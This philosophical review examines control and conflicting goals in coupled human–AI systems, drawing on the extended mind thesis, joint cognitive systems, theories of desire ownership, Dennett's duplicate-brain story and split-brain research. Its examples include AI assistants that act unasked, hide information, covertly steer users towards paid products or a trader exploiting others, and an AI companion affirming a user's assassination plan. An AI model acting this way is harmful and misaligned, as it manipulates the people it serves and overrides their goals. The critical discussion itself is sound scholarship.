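# Conflicting Goals and Control in Coupled Human–AI Cognitive Systems

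## What it means for a person and an AI to form one cognitive system

A coupled human–AI cognitive system is a person and an AI system that influence each other continuously, and so closely that researchers explain what they do together as the behaviour of one system. The idea has roots in philosophy of mind, where some hold that tools outside the head can be parts of a person's mind, and in engineering research on automated workplaces, where some hold that designers should treat an operator and a machine as a single unit. Writers in both fields have mostly asked whether the combination thinks, or how well it performs. When both parts can pursue goals, another question is whose goals the combination serves.

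Suppose a person relies all day on an AI assistant that drafts messages, recommends things to read and buy, and places orders without asking each time. The person then goes on a diet and gives up takeaway meals. The assistant, which works from a long record of past orders, keeps showing takeaway offers and pictures of a favourite chicken dish, and then a pizza arrives that the person never ordered. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024) describe a case like this in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* and remark that the assistant "seems to have other plans". They allow that it may adjust in time, but until it does, it keeps steering the person towards the habit they are trying to break. If the two form one system, it is unclear what that system's goal is.

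### The extended mind

The extended mind thesis is the view that things outside the head can be literal parts of a person's mind. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins its case for this view with Tetris, a computer game in which shapes fall down the screen and the player has to fit each one into a slot. The player can rotate a shape in imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. The paper cites David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that a quarter-turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to select it. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, which people would normally work out in their heads.

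Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates the image as fast as the computer does. The implant's work looks like part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. Excluding the button for that reason would assume that the skull is an important boundary, which is the point in dispute. They conclude that a process outside the head is cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

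For Clark and Chalmers, a person and an outside component form a coupled system only when each influences the other, every component actively helps produce behaviour, and removing the outside component would lower competence just as removing part of the brain would. An outside component that aids thinking in this way, and whose benefit is lost when it is removed, is a cognitive extender. The assistant in the diet case is an AI extender, a term Clowes and colleagues take from Vold and Hernández-Orallo.

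The better-known half of the argument concerns belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory, and Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. If Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, as one could object, then Inga believed only that the address was in her memory, and nobody explains her trip that way.

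Four features of the notebook make the case persuasive. Otto uses it constantly and rarely acts without it where it would be relevant. He can easily get at the information in it. He trusts it, automatically endorsing what he reads. And he consciously endorsed each entry earlier, which is why the entry is there. Clark and Chalmers call this last condition arguable, since people may pick up beliefs without ever consciously accepting them, and *Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later defence of the thesis, lists only the first three. Whether the fourth is required matters for AI, because an assistant that composes new recommendations every hour can meet the first three conditions even though the person has never endorsed much of what it produces.

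It is unclear how many people form one cognitive system with their software. Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would fail their conditions unless the user was unusually reliant, skilled and trusting, and Clark later ruled out mobile access to Google because people do not automatically accept what it returns. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) goes further, presenting evidence from scheduling, communication, preferences and knowledge work that the preconditions for AI running in the background of daily life to become part of a user's cognition are already observable. Its criteria are that the person and the system adapt to each other and are causally coupled, and that the system does the job a mental function would do. The paper argues that anyone who accepts that these criteria are met, but denies that the system is part of the user's cognition, must either reject functionalism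 (the view that a state's role makes it mental) or name something specific that the system lacks. This argument is more a challenge to sceptics than a finding, and the framework's five predictions could be used to test it.

An assistant also does many things that no brain does, which makes the parity principle hard to apply. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of theorists who don't require a tool to match what the brain does. They hold that a tool can extend the mind by complementing the brain, provided that the cognitive process emerges from the interaction between person and tool and would be different without the tool.

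Other philosophers reject the whole picture in favor of embedded cognition, the view that tools influence thinking and may improve it a lot, but the mind stays inside the body. Clowes and colleagues show how this disagreement affects responsibility with the example of Janet, a recruitment consultant whose AI system turns out to discriminate between candidates. The blame seems to fall on the developer if the system is only a tool, but the biased decisions look like Janet's if it is part of her mind.

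### One mind with a part, or two agents with a task

Clark and Chalmers add a Twin Otto, who walks to 51st Street because his notebook wrongly gives that as the museum's address. The notebook determines where he goes, but he is still going to see an exhibition, and nothing in the notebook could make him want something else. Even when an intruder alters the entry, as Clowes and colleagues imagine, the rival purpose belongs to the intruder, so Otto and his notebook are still one agent with an unusual memory.

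Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, defines a cognitive system as one that is goal directed and uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. People are cognitive systems, and engineers can build artificial ones. A person and such a machine can together form a larger cognitive system, an idea Woods and Erik Hollnagel had proposed in 1983 under the name "joint cognitive system". It differs from an extended mind, which is one person plus a part, in that it consists of two cognitive agents doing one task.

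*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human–AI collaboration, finds the same contrast in two founding texts of the 1960s. Licklider's "man-computer symbiosis" is a partnership with a colleague one interacts with, while Engelbart's programme for augmenting the intellect describes an environment one inhabits and controls. The assistant in the diet case resembles Engelbart's environment when it completes the person's sentences and Licklider's colleague when it orders dinner unasked. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, counts this ability to initiate actions among the differences between AI systems and earlier machines, which acted only on instructions.

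The engineering literature treats the joint system as cognitive because it can control what it does. Linköping University's account of the field puts the performance of the whole system above the interaction between its parts. That emphasis suits a designer who wants a plant to run well, but it can obscure cases where a person and a machine behave in an orderly way together while serving the goal of only one of them.

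Woods studied the interaction by imagining a computer consultant of the kind that developers were then building. The user opens a session, the machine prompts for data and presents a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. In Woods's analysis, the machine controls this exchange even though the human is nominally in charge, and the human's role is reduced to gathering data for the machine and filtering out its bad answers.

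### Agents, goals and kinds of control

Whether the assistant is a second agent depends on how we define an agent. For questions of control, it is useful to define an agent as a system that selects actions because they serve its goals, and a goal as a state of affairs that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards. Neither definition requires consciousness. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) breaks agency down into seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from error, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system, yet it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton count both as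 low-grade agents. A grain of sand that followed the same path as the larva would not be an agent, because the current would be carrying it.

They also observe that the end goals of present AI agents mostly come from the humans who operate them, while the systems form their own sub-goals and plans. A goal that came from someone else is still a goal on this definition. If a company trained the diet assistant to sell meals, the assistant steers towards selling meals. Clowes and colleagues warn that easy-to-use software can obscure its makers' aims. Chai and Railton add that a group of agents can itself be an agent. A joint system could therefore, in principle, steer towards a goal that neither part has.

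"Control" covers several powers that different parties can hold at once. Action control is the power to determine what the joint system does next, and goal control is the power to determine what it is trying to achieve. A passenger in a driverless taxi has goal control because they name the destination, while the car has action control because it sets the lane and speed. Override is the power to block the other part's action or end the coupling. A dieter can override an AI assistant that orders pizza by refusing the delivery and deleting the assistant, but this doesn't make the assistant help with the diet.

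A person can also have the authority to override an AI without being able to use it well. The user of Woods's consultant is responsible for the outcome and may in principle reject any answer, but has little basis for judging it. Woods expected such users either to reject every answer or to stop overriding the machine altogether, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious. He quotes a complaint about circuit-design software that completes all but five wires of a layout. The engineer who must finish it does not know why the program placed anything where it did, and has to rethink the problem from the beginning. Xu holds that humans should keep final decision-making authority over AI systems. Woods's argument implies that granting this authority is easier than making it usable. Coupling makes override harder still, because if removing the outside component lowers the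 person's competence, switching off a more useful assistant lowers it further.

A simple test of who has goal control is whose goal the outcome follows when the person and the AI disagree. Smooth cooperation is no evidence, because the outcome would look the same whichever of them was in control. The test requires finding or staging enough disagreements to see a pattern, since an assistant might prevail over dinner and nothing else. It can still miss cases where the AI has changed what the person wants. Clowes and colleagues report a worry of Delacroix and Veale that smart technologies gradually coax people into becoming what the technology took them to be. If an assistant coaxes a dieter into wanting takeaways again, the two no longer disagree, and the outcome follows the person's current goal. To catch this, the comparison has to include what the person wanted before the assistant began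 to influence them.

### Why the parts come to disagree

The assistant may order the same unwanted pizza for different reasons. Its final goal may differ from the person's, as when it aims to increase sales and the person wants to lose weight. It may share the person's goal but hold different beliefs about how to reach it. For example, its model may predict that people who never allow themselves a treat give up within a month, so that one pizza now protects the diet. Or it may be set to serve whatever the person wants but wrongly infer from five years of orders that they want pizza this evening.

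A human adviser can also misread a user's problem. Woods cites studies by Alty and Coombs of advisers who helped university computer users face to face. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser controlled the conversation, asked for particular facts and produced a solution, often to a problem that was only close to the user's. In the better sessions, the adviser and user shared control while they worked out what the problem was.

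The causes have different remedies, so trying the remedies is a rough way to tell the causes apart. A plain statement about the diet should clear up a misreading. If the two parties share a goal, evidence about which diets last should bring them closer to agreement, and the person may be the one who changes course. If the offers continue after both remedies have been tried, a different final goal becomes the more likely explanation, though a software fault would look much the same from outside.

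The claim at issue is that two intelligent agents coupled into one system will dispute control of it. This assumes that their goals diverge, that each has some power over the outcome, and that no prior arrangement settles who gives way.

An opposing view is that a true part of a person cannot have a dispute with them. One argument for this draws on Clark's conditions, which require that a person accept the output of a part of their mind more or less automatically. Once the person starts to contest that output, the condition fails, so its source is outside their mind at that moment. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, reach a related view through a different argument. They argue that researchers should model AI as a component of the coupled human–AI system instead of as a separate agent, and that misalignment is then a property of the whole system.

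The argument from automatic acceptance rules out disputes between a person and a part of their mind only by definition, so the practical conflict remains. Being part of a mind also doesn't settle which part prevails. The philosopher Keith Butler objected to the extended mind that the brain always has the final say, which would leave notebooks and other props outside the real cognitive system. Clark replied by applying the same rule inside the head. If only the frontal lobes had the final say, the mind would shrink to the frontal lobes, and perhaps no part of the brain has it. Philosophers dispute whether something with its own goals can be part of a person. But if Clark is right about the brain, a single mind can already contain conflicting parts with none permanently in charge, as when someone on a diet craves pizza.

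## When the notebook becomes an adviser: one extended mind or two minds

Otto's paper notebook has no goals, while a human adviser has many. Software that starts out like the notebook could become like the adviser through small changes, and Otto might not notice any of them. Going through the changes in order shows which ones we can detect using the conditions for being part of a mind, and which ones we would miss.

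Suppose first that Otto moves to an electronic notebook that reorders his entries so that the addresses he looks up most come first. Little seems to have changed. People also recall information more easily when they use it often, and Otto still wrote every entry himself.

The notebook then begins to recommend things. When Otto looks up the museum, it adds that Thursday mornings are quiet and that he would probably like the drawings. He never endorsed this advice, so the notebook now fails the disputed condition of prior endorsement. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the early examples of extended minds mostly concerned memory, where a good aid stays as its user left it. They contrast this with a smart racket that anticipates a player and adjusts their movements during a game in ways the player is not fully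 aware of. The player may still feel an uninterrupted flow. Philosophers usually take that feeling as a sign that a tool has become part of its user, but with devices like this it is poor evidence that the action comes from the person alone.

Next the notebook withholds entries that its model classifies as out of date or upsetting. Biological memory loses things too, so the parity principle doesn't obviously rule out counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind. But Otto can no longer easily reach a hidden entry, so by Clark and Chalmers's conditions it stops being one of his beliefs. The notebook has changed what he believes by hiding the entry. The philosopher Robert Clowes has also proposed that an artefact counts as part of a person's mind only if they can scrutinise and revise what it holds, which Otto can't do with entries he can't find.

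Finally, the company behind the notebook trains it to sell tickets for a private gallery. When Otto asks about exhibitions, the notebook now lists the gallery first and leaves out the museum. If Otto doesn't notice, he uses the notebook as constantly, reaches it as easily and trusts it as much as before. The notebook therefore still meets the conditions of use, access and trust, because they describe how closely a device is coupled to a person, not the device's goal. Requiring prior endorsement would exclude the sales pitch, but it would also exclude the helpful tip about Thursday mornings.

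### Extension, collaboration and replacement

A test that looks at the device itself comes from Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, who write A for the person and E for the outside element. Three of their expressions describe what can happen when the two come together:

- A[E] is a person extended by E. The result operates as one individual with more abilities.
- A+E is a collective, in which A and E each contribute to a joint result.
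- A←E is a person whom E replaces or overrides.

They also write A[∅] for the extended person once the extender is gone. Most of the safety problems they discuss under atrophy concern A[∅], because someone who has relied on an extender for years may be worse off without it than if they had never used it.

Their example is translation. A program that translates a whole text on its own is an outside service. Someone who studies the output and picks up its better phrases has learned from the machine and, for those phrases, no longer needs it. In the case of A[E], a person who knows a little of both languages works through the text with an interactive translator, correcting the output where it makes no sense, and can do better than either could alone.

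Hernández-Orallo and Vold call E's lack of autonomy "crucial" to seeing this as an extension and not a collaboration. The interactive translator provides a skill, but the person brings the task, controls how the tool contributes, and judges the result. Only the person is carrying out a task, so there is only one agent. An autonomous system performs the task itself, so someone working alongside it has something more like a colleague. Hernández-Orallo and Vold therefore hold that what the extended person (A[E]) creates should belong to A, whereas collaborators (A+E) would share what they create.

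They admit that the distinction is not sharp, and one of their own examples is a problem for the claim that an autonomous E rules out extension. They suggest that a parent can sometimes extend a child, and that members of highly interdependent couples can extend each other. Parents are autonomous by any standard. If these cases count, an autonomous E can still extend A, and the choice between A[E] and A+E depends partly on whether one is asking about the child's abilities or about what the family does together. A can also be an AI system that a person extends, which fits Woods's computer consultant rather well, since its user mainly gathered data for it.

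### The dilemma

The claim about autonomy implies that no single human–AI mind can contain two parties in dispute. If Otto's adviser has no goals of its own, it can't be a party to a dispute, though Otto may be struggling with a fault in the device or with the company that made it. If the adviser does have its own goals, it is a collaborator, and Otto and the adviser are two minds working closely together.

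This reasoning treats having goals and being autonomous as the same thing, but a system can have goals without being autonomous. Hernández-Orallo and Vold describe non-autonomous systems as ones that do not perform tasks on their own. The notebook that sells gallery tickets fits this description because it can act only through Otto. Yet if he ignores its first suggestion, it tries another, and it keeps steering him towards a sale. That is enough for a goal in the sense that matters for control, so the notebook can be an extender by their test and still work against Otto. Their own warnings allow for something like this. They expect trouble from extenders that monitor people and search for the interventions that best improve some metric, which could degenerate into manipulation. One could save the dilemma by defining autonomy to include having any goal at all, but then it would be true only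 by definition, and the notebook would still steer Otto towards a sale.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo deny that present AI systems are either autonomous agents or passive tools. People put up a stop sign for a purpose, though the sign itself has no understanding of it. An AI system trained on traffic data could design a new layout of signs, each serving a purpose that no person had chosen for it individually. They call such output "purpose-structured", to distinguish it from the purposeful behaviour of people. When a person thinks with such a system, its contributions become part of how the person intentionally produces something, and the person keeps some sense of being the author. They call this midtention. An example is a writer accepting suggested words in the middle of a sentence. They place midtention between conversation, where two parties exchange whole sentences or ideas, and devices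 that would intervene in the brain directly.

On this account, Otto is the only agent, and the aim that opposes his belongs to the company. The account is right about the final aim but less satisfying about the details. The notebook used its information about Otto to determine that he should hear about sculpture on Thursday and never hear about the museum again, and nobody at the company made that decision.

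*Hallucinating with AI* gives another reason to doubt that having goals excludes something from a cognitive process. When a long-married couple reminisce, each adds details and corrects the other. Some researchers hold that the memory belongs to the pair rather than to either person alone, even though each spouse has goals. The paper argues that a chatbot is both a cognitive tool and a "quasi-Other" that people experience as a conversational partner. It also treats distributed cognition as a matter of degree, in which case there may be no exact step at which the notebook stops being part of Otto's mind.

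A spouse can also catch a person's errors, which a quasi-Other may not do. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his AI companion about his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Over weeks of conversation, it affirmed his delusions and told him the plan was viable, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail and the companion were closely coupled and, as far as the paper describes the case, not in conflict, but it would have been better if the companion had opposed his plan.

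### Opposed desires in one mind

Ordinary inner conflict tests the dilemma more directly. If opposed goals always meant separate minds, a dieter who craves pizza would be two people. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of inner conflict that involves a device. Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD, has anxiety attacks in which he feels driven to bully and disturb his teammates. He usually tries to resist, and sometimes succeeds with enormous effort. Then he gets a smartwatch that detects the physical signs of an attack, buzzes, and reminds him to take calming actions. His teammates say he is like a different person.

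Ilari had two opposed motives before the watch, and nobody would say he had two minds. The watch strengthened the motive he already sided with and didn't add a third. Opposed goals alone therefore don't divide a mind, so the second half of the dilemma is too simple.

But Ilari's urge and his resolve draw on the same memories and the same view of the gym, and neither can lead to plans hidden from the other. Otto's adviser, by contrast, has its own model of him, may hold information he has never seen, and could keep selling tickets to other customers after he dies. In a better version of the dilemma, a mind divides when opposed goals come with separate beliefs and separate means of pursuing them. The strongest human test of that version comes from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of the brain.

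*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, defines an agent as any thing or group of things whose actions serve "relatively coherent goals". The word "relatively" has to leave room for some internal conflict, since a dieter who is tempted by food is still one agent. Otto and his adviser might likewise count as one agent if they agree about nearly everything and clash only over galleries. But if the adviser works against Otto whenever doing so is profitable, treating them as two agents gives better predictions. The number of agents is therefore partly an empirical question, and the answer would depend on how often they clash and over what.

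### Who is the agent

One can accept that minds extend and still deny that agents do. On this view, Otto's memory may include his notebook, but only Otto decides and acts. The main reason is that an agent has to experience itself as the source of its actions and be aware of its intentions as its own. Chalmers, who co-created the Otto example, has argued that consciousness doesn't extend in the way that memory might. He proposes that consciousness requires information that is directly available for controlling the whole system, whereas Otto has to see what is in his notebook before he can use it. If Chalmers is right and agency requires consciousness, then agency doesn't extend either.

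A hypothetical crime supports the same conclusion. Otto commits the crime and later remembers it only by reading his notebook. If the agent were Otto plus the notebook, a court would have to punish the pair, but it seems clear that it should punish Otto alone. This case is a better reason to look for an argument than an argument in itself, because a theory can have odd consequences and still be true.

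The view explicitly covers only artefacts without intentions. A person and a machine with its own intentions and consciousness would form a system with more than one subject, which would need the kind of analysis that philosophers give to groups. If the ticket-selling notebook's steering towards sales counts as an intention, the argument doesn't apply to the notebook. Otherwise, Otto is the only agent, but that doesn't explain why he keeps spending his afternoons in ways that benefit the gallery.

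Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza defend extended agents on moral grounds. In their view, a device that someone has consciously adopted and thoroughly integrated is part of the agent, so it no longer threatens the agent's autonomy from outside. They also argue that someone who suddenly loses such a device is not quite the same moral agent, and that it would be unfair to hold them to the same standards as before. Their point about loss is persuasive, but their point about threats is weaker for software, because an update can alter the device long after its user agreed to adopt it.

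Telakivi and colleagues examine how the device affects the person's capacities. They count someone as a moral agent if the person can choose freely, can deliberate about what they ought to do in light of moral reasons, and has the motivation and ability to act on that deliberation. They then imagine devices that supply or damage each capacity. Riku can't read other people's emotions, so he can't consider them until a smart helmet reads them for him. Jari buys a memory enhancer that sometimes feeds him vivid events that never happened, and he starts basing moral decisions on them. Sari hands hard moral decisions to a "moral enhancer" and gradually loses the motivation to do the right thing because its prompts don't feel like her own.

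Reko's case is closest to Otto's. He is busy, so he takes on a cognitive assistant that schedules his tasks, drafts his messages and occasionally advises him to drop something. This works well until he notices that his daily choices now come from the assistant. In Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notation, Reko seems to have gone from A[E] to A←E. This shift did not require the assistant to have a rival final goal, since it was meant to make him more efficient, as he had asked.

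Telakivi and colleagues notice that our intuitions about these cases differ. With his helmet, Riku seems to be a moral agent in situations where he was not one before, so the helmet seems to be part of the agent. Reko seems to be an agent whom his assistant is suppressing, so the assistant seems to be outside him. They suggest that this difference may be justified, because whether something is part of a cognitive system and whether it is part of an agent are separate questions. If certain capacities make someone a moral agent, then something is part of the agent if it supplies those capacities, but not if it damages them.

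On this view, the notebook stops being part of Otto as an agent when it starts to damage his ability to choose, deliberate or act. Withholding information could help or harm that ability. Hiding fifty outdated addresses may help him decide, while hiding the museum prevents him from considering it. One problem with this view is that the boundary depends on results. Reko's assistant may have run the same program throughout, yet it would have been part of him in the first month and outside him in the sixth. The view also implies that no part of an agent can undermine that agent, because anything that does so stops counting as a part. This may be hard to reconcile with the fact that people sabotage their own plans.

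In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), as summarized in *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark argues that AI systems can in principle function as extended parts of a person's cognition, and that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical practices that keep what they delegate from degrading their own thinking. This is in tension with the older condition of automatic trust, since a person who is checking a source is not simply accepting it. The two can perhaps coexist if Otto relies on the notebook from hour to hour and audits it every few months. Such an audit would catch a wrong address more easily than a hidden aim, because each trip to the gallery may be a good suggestion and the bias would show only in the pattern of suggestions.

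### What makes a goal one's own

Suppose the adviser succeeds. After a year of well-timed suggestions, Otto has come to love the gallery's sculpture and says he is glad to have found it. He and the adviser no longer disagree about where to go. Whether anyone has overruled him depends on whether the new desire is really his.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo give a shorter version of the problem. You are ordering fish on a hot day and hesitating over the wine when your AI glasses whisper the name of a white, "Txakoli Generative". The suggestion is based on your taste and the wine list. It suits you, so you order it. Two other wines on the list would have suited you equally well, but this one's maker had paid for promotion.

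In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of what makes a goal a person's own. People have first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, and second-order desires about those desires. A desire is a person's own if the person wants it to move them to act. An addict who takes the drug while wishing that the craving would not move him is acting on a desire that is not fully his. Otto wants to be someone who goes to see sculpture, so on this account the desire is his. It doesn't matter that a sales program put it there, just as it doesn't matter if someone else got the same desire from an aunt who made him go to museums.

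The adviser could have planted the endorsement along with the desire. Frankfurt accepted this, and held that even someone whose character a manipulator had created could be responsible for acting on it. Apparent endorsement may also be only familiarity. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical paper, describes a hypothetical investor whose AI trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. Its trades feel like hers, so she approves them all, and she doesn't recognise it as a violation when the agent starts exploiting less-informed traders. The paper offers predictions, not measurements, so how often this happens is unknown. But the example shows a weakness in using approval as a test, since people will approve the choices of a system that imitates them closely without thinking about them. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo add that people also adopt an AI's suggestions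 out of trust, laziness or fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's. Frankfurt's account requires an actual second-order desire, and none of these reasons for approving guarantees one.

Historical accounts focus on how the desire arose. In John Christman's 1991 version, the test is whether the person would have resisted the process that produced the desire if they had paid attention to it. The person must be able to reflect on that process without self-deception or interference. Christman doesn't require people to create their desires from nothing, so the aunt's influence passes the test as long as her nephew would have gone along with it after understanding what she was doing.

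This test can go either way for Otto. If he learned that the gallery had paid for every suggestion and that the notebook had hidden the museum, he might not mind, because he likes the sculpture and would have gone anyway. Then the desire is his by both Frankfurt's test and Christman's. Or he might feel used, in which case it is his by Frankfurt's test but not by Christman's. Because Otto has Alzheimer's disease, he can't remember how the desire developed. The only record of it is in the notebook, so the device whose influence he would need to examine also controls the evidence.

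Christman's test is less reliable when the adviser has altered Otto's standards as well as his tastes, because Otto may then look back at the whole process and approve of it by the standards the adviser gave him. We could avoid this by asking what Otto would have said before he got the device, but that gives the earlier Otto too much authority, since many people have acquired good goals through an education they would have resisted at the start.

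The extended mind thesis doesn't seem to settle ownership by itself. *AI as IA* (2025) considers Theodore, who relies on an AI adviser for ethical reasoning. Even if the device is part of his mind, it seems too quick to conclude that he reasons authentically whenever it does. A mind can contain cravings and intrusive thoughts that its owner disowns, so being in Theodore's mind would not make a conclusion his in Frankfurt's sense. The paper also mentions a safeguard that doesn't depend on where his mind ends. Users could override the advice, or follow it only after carefully considering the device's justification. Theodore would then have reasons he had examined himself, though he would still be relying on the device to present them fairly.

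### Intentions that belong to the pair

The owner of a goal could also be the pair itself. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that a person and an AI system can together have intentions that are not reducible to those of either. Traditional theories of collective intention exclude AI from the start because they require each member to have certain mental states, such as beliefs about what the others intend. The paper considers it a mistake to judge the whole by the inner properties of its parts, and proposes three functional criteria instead: the parts must have aligned goals, their abilities must complement each other, and their interaction must be stable enough to survive errors and changing conditions.

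Its main example is a flood rescue in which human operators and autonomous drones must choose between evacuating civilians and dealing with a fire that threatens nearby buildings. The AI component may depart from the preset protocol and put evacuation first. The paper attributes this adaptive behaviour to the whole system, which is committed to effective rescue beyond just following rules.

Critics of such views worry about cognitive bloat. If contributing to a task were enough for membership, a scholar who looks things up online would have a mind that includes Google's servers. The paper replies that a component must be both inseparable from how the system processes information and indispensable to it. This excludes the search engine, though the paper concedes that such integration is still hard to measure accurately. A second objection is that acting together requires mutual understanding,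 which people reach through shared experience and an AI cannot reach. The paper responds with the example of a radiologist who learns what a tumour-detection system's confidence levels and typical errors mean, while the system improves through feedback. It argues that this mutual adjustment is enough for coordinated action, even if only one of them experiences anything.

A result that neither part intended is also not necessarily one that the pair intended. The paper describes a hiring committee that uses a biased AI screening tool, stops questioning its ratings, and discriminates more than its members would have alone. The extra discrimination emerges from the interaction, but it looks like a side effect rather than a goal unless the committee and its software steer back towards it after someone corrects the ratings.

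Requiring aligned goals also limits how well the theory can explain conflict. Otto and the ticket-selling notebook don't have aligned goals, so they are not a collective agent and have no joint intention to settle their dispute. The theory also requires the human member to keep control over the system's goals, so it takes for granted who is in charge. It is more useful when the parties share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, as drones and operators might about which street to clear first.

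## One body with two controllers: Dennett's duplicate brain and split-brain patients

Otto and the ticket-selling notebook have different goals because they have different histories. A story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes how two controllers with the same history and goals could also come into conflict. Split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, provide some evidence about real brains.

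### Dennett's spare brain

In *Where Am I?* (1978), Dennett narrates a story in which the Pentagon asks him to recover a warhead stuck a mile under Tulsa. The warhead's radiation harms only brains, so surgeons remove his, keep it alive in a vat in Houston, and replace every nerve they cut with a radio link to his body. He names the brain Yorick. The links fail underground and he loses that body, but he later wakes up with a new one and visits Yorick. On a whim, he switches off Yorick's transmitter. When he did this before the mission, he slumped into the technicians' arms, but this time nothing happens.

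A computer program called Hubert is now running the narrator's body. Before the first operation, the scientists copied the structure and speed of his brain's information processing into Hubert, and they have sent it the same signals as the brain, Yorick, ever since. They compared the two over days and weeks and found identical outputs, although no signal passes directly between them. A master switch determines whose output reaches the body, and the narrator can flip it in the middle of a sentence and finish the sentence without a pause. The one not in control still receives everything the body senses, but its commands don't reach the body.

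Dennett carries the switch on his belt, with its positions unmarked. At the end of a lecture he flips it again, and the spare Dennett shouts with relief. Two weeks earlier, Hubert and Yorick had drifted slightly out of step. Their slightly different states made them respond differently to the next signal, which widened the gap, and it soon became large. For those two weeks the spare Dennett heard his own voice say things he didn't mean, which he compares to being possessed.

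Dennett doesn't explain what started the drift, and two perfect copies with identical input would not diverge. But one small error is enough to make them diverge if nothing corrects it. The spare could tell what the other was doing because they shared a body, while the one in charge had no idea that the spare disagreed or even existed as a separate person.

Their similarity also gave the brain and its duplicate something to fight over. Earlier in the story, the narrator worries that if there were two Dennetts, he would become his own rival for his wife's affections. Two people can't both be the one who lives this life, so copying the wish to be that person creates a conflict.

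The copy connected to the body has action control, regardless of either copy's goals. Because he also carries the switch, he has the override as well. For two weeks an observer would see no sign of a dispute, since only one copy can act. After the switch is flipped, the new controller promises to find the other a second body, and to toss a coin if both want the present one. The other can hear this promise but cannot enforce it.

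### What happens when surgeons cut the corpus callosum

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres (neuroscientist Michael Miller, quoted in Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). Surgeons sometimes cut it to reduce severe epileptic seizures, in an operation called a callosotomy. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand and receives input from the opposite half of the visual field. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere.

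According to The Scientist's *Split Brain Syndrome*, Roger Sperry had found in animals that each divided hemisphere has its own perception, learning and memory, which he called an "independent mental sphere". In the 1960s he and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing split-brain patients by presenting things to one hemisphere at a time. With their eyes closed, a patient can name a comb held in the right hand but not one held in the left. When told to use the object in their left hand, however, they comb their hair with it.

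Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe what happens when "hot" appears on the left of a patient's visual field and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog" but draws a fire when asked to draw the word with the left hand. Patients never report the combined idea of a hot dog.

Their own patient TJ, whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum, insisted that she felt nothing when the researchers put an object in her left hand. But when they touched a finger of that hand, she could point accurately to the spot with her left thumb. They also asked her to copy patterns with coloured blocks. Using her right hand, she couldn't arrange four blocks into a square, and she said that something must be wrong with her vision. She then copied most of the patterns quickly with her left hand. The researchers treat this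 as an anecdote, since she tried only two patterns with her right hand. Still, it suggests that patients may sincerely explain their own behaviour without access to the information that would explain it.

These experiments are evidence of separate beliefs within one body. They are weaker evidence of separate goals, because showing "hot" to one hemisphere and "dog" to the other does not put their goals in conflict.

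### Hands at cross purposes

Some patients with damage to the corpus callosum do seem to have opposed goals. Mark (2025), in *Alien Hand*, reviews cases of alien or anarchic hand, in which a hand does something apparently purposeful that the patient did not intend. Patients have put on clothes with one hand while the other took them off. One man's hand unzipped his jacket while he was shaving with the other, and another patient was driving safely with one hand when the other tried to take the steering wheel. *Interlimb Transfer of Reach Adaptation Does Not Require an Intact Corpus Callosum* describes MS, a woman who had had a brain haemorrhage. When she opened her wardrobe with one hand to choose clothes, the other hand would shut it.

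Such conflicts are rare. Mark cites a hospital where five of the 157 patients (3%) seen over 11 years with strokes affecting the corpus callosum had an alien hand. In a series of 15 callosotomy patients, three had a persistent alien hand, which is a higher rate but from a small group. *Long‐term follow‐up seizure outcomes after corpus callosotomy* says studies report an acute disconnection syndrome in about 12% of patients after surgery. However, *Surgical Aspects of Corpus Callosotomy* lists the syndrome's main symptoms as reduced speech, weakness in one leg and incontinence, so the 12% figure doesn't measure how often hands conflict.

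An alien hand typically appears days or weeks after an injury and goes away within a year, but in some patients it lasts for years. MS's conflicts had mostly stopped two and a half years after her haemorrhage, but occasionally came back under stress. The three callosotomy patients whose alien hand persisted were all left-handed, so the right hemisphere controlled their preferred hand, while their language depended mainly on the left. The conflict may have lasted because neither hemisphere was dominant in both.

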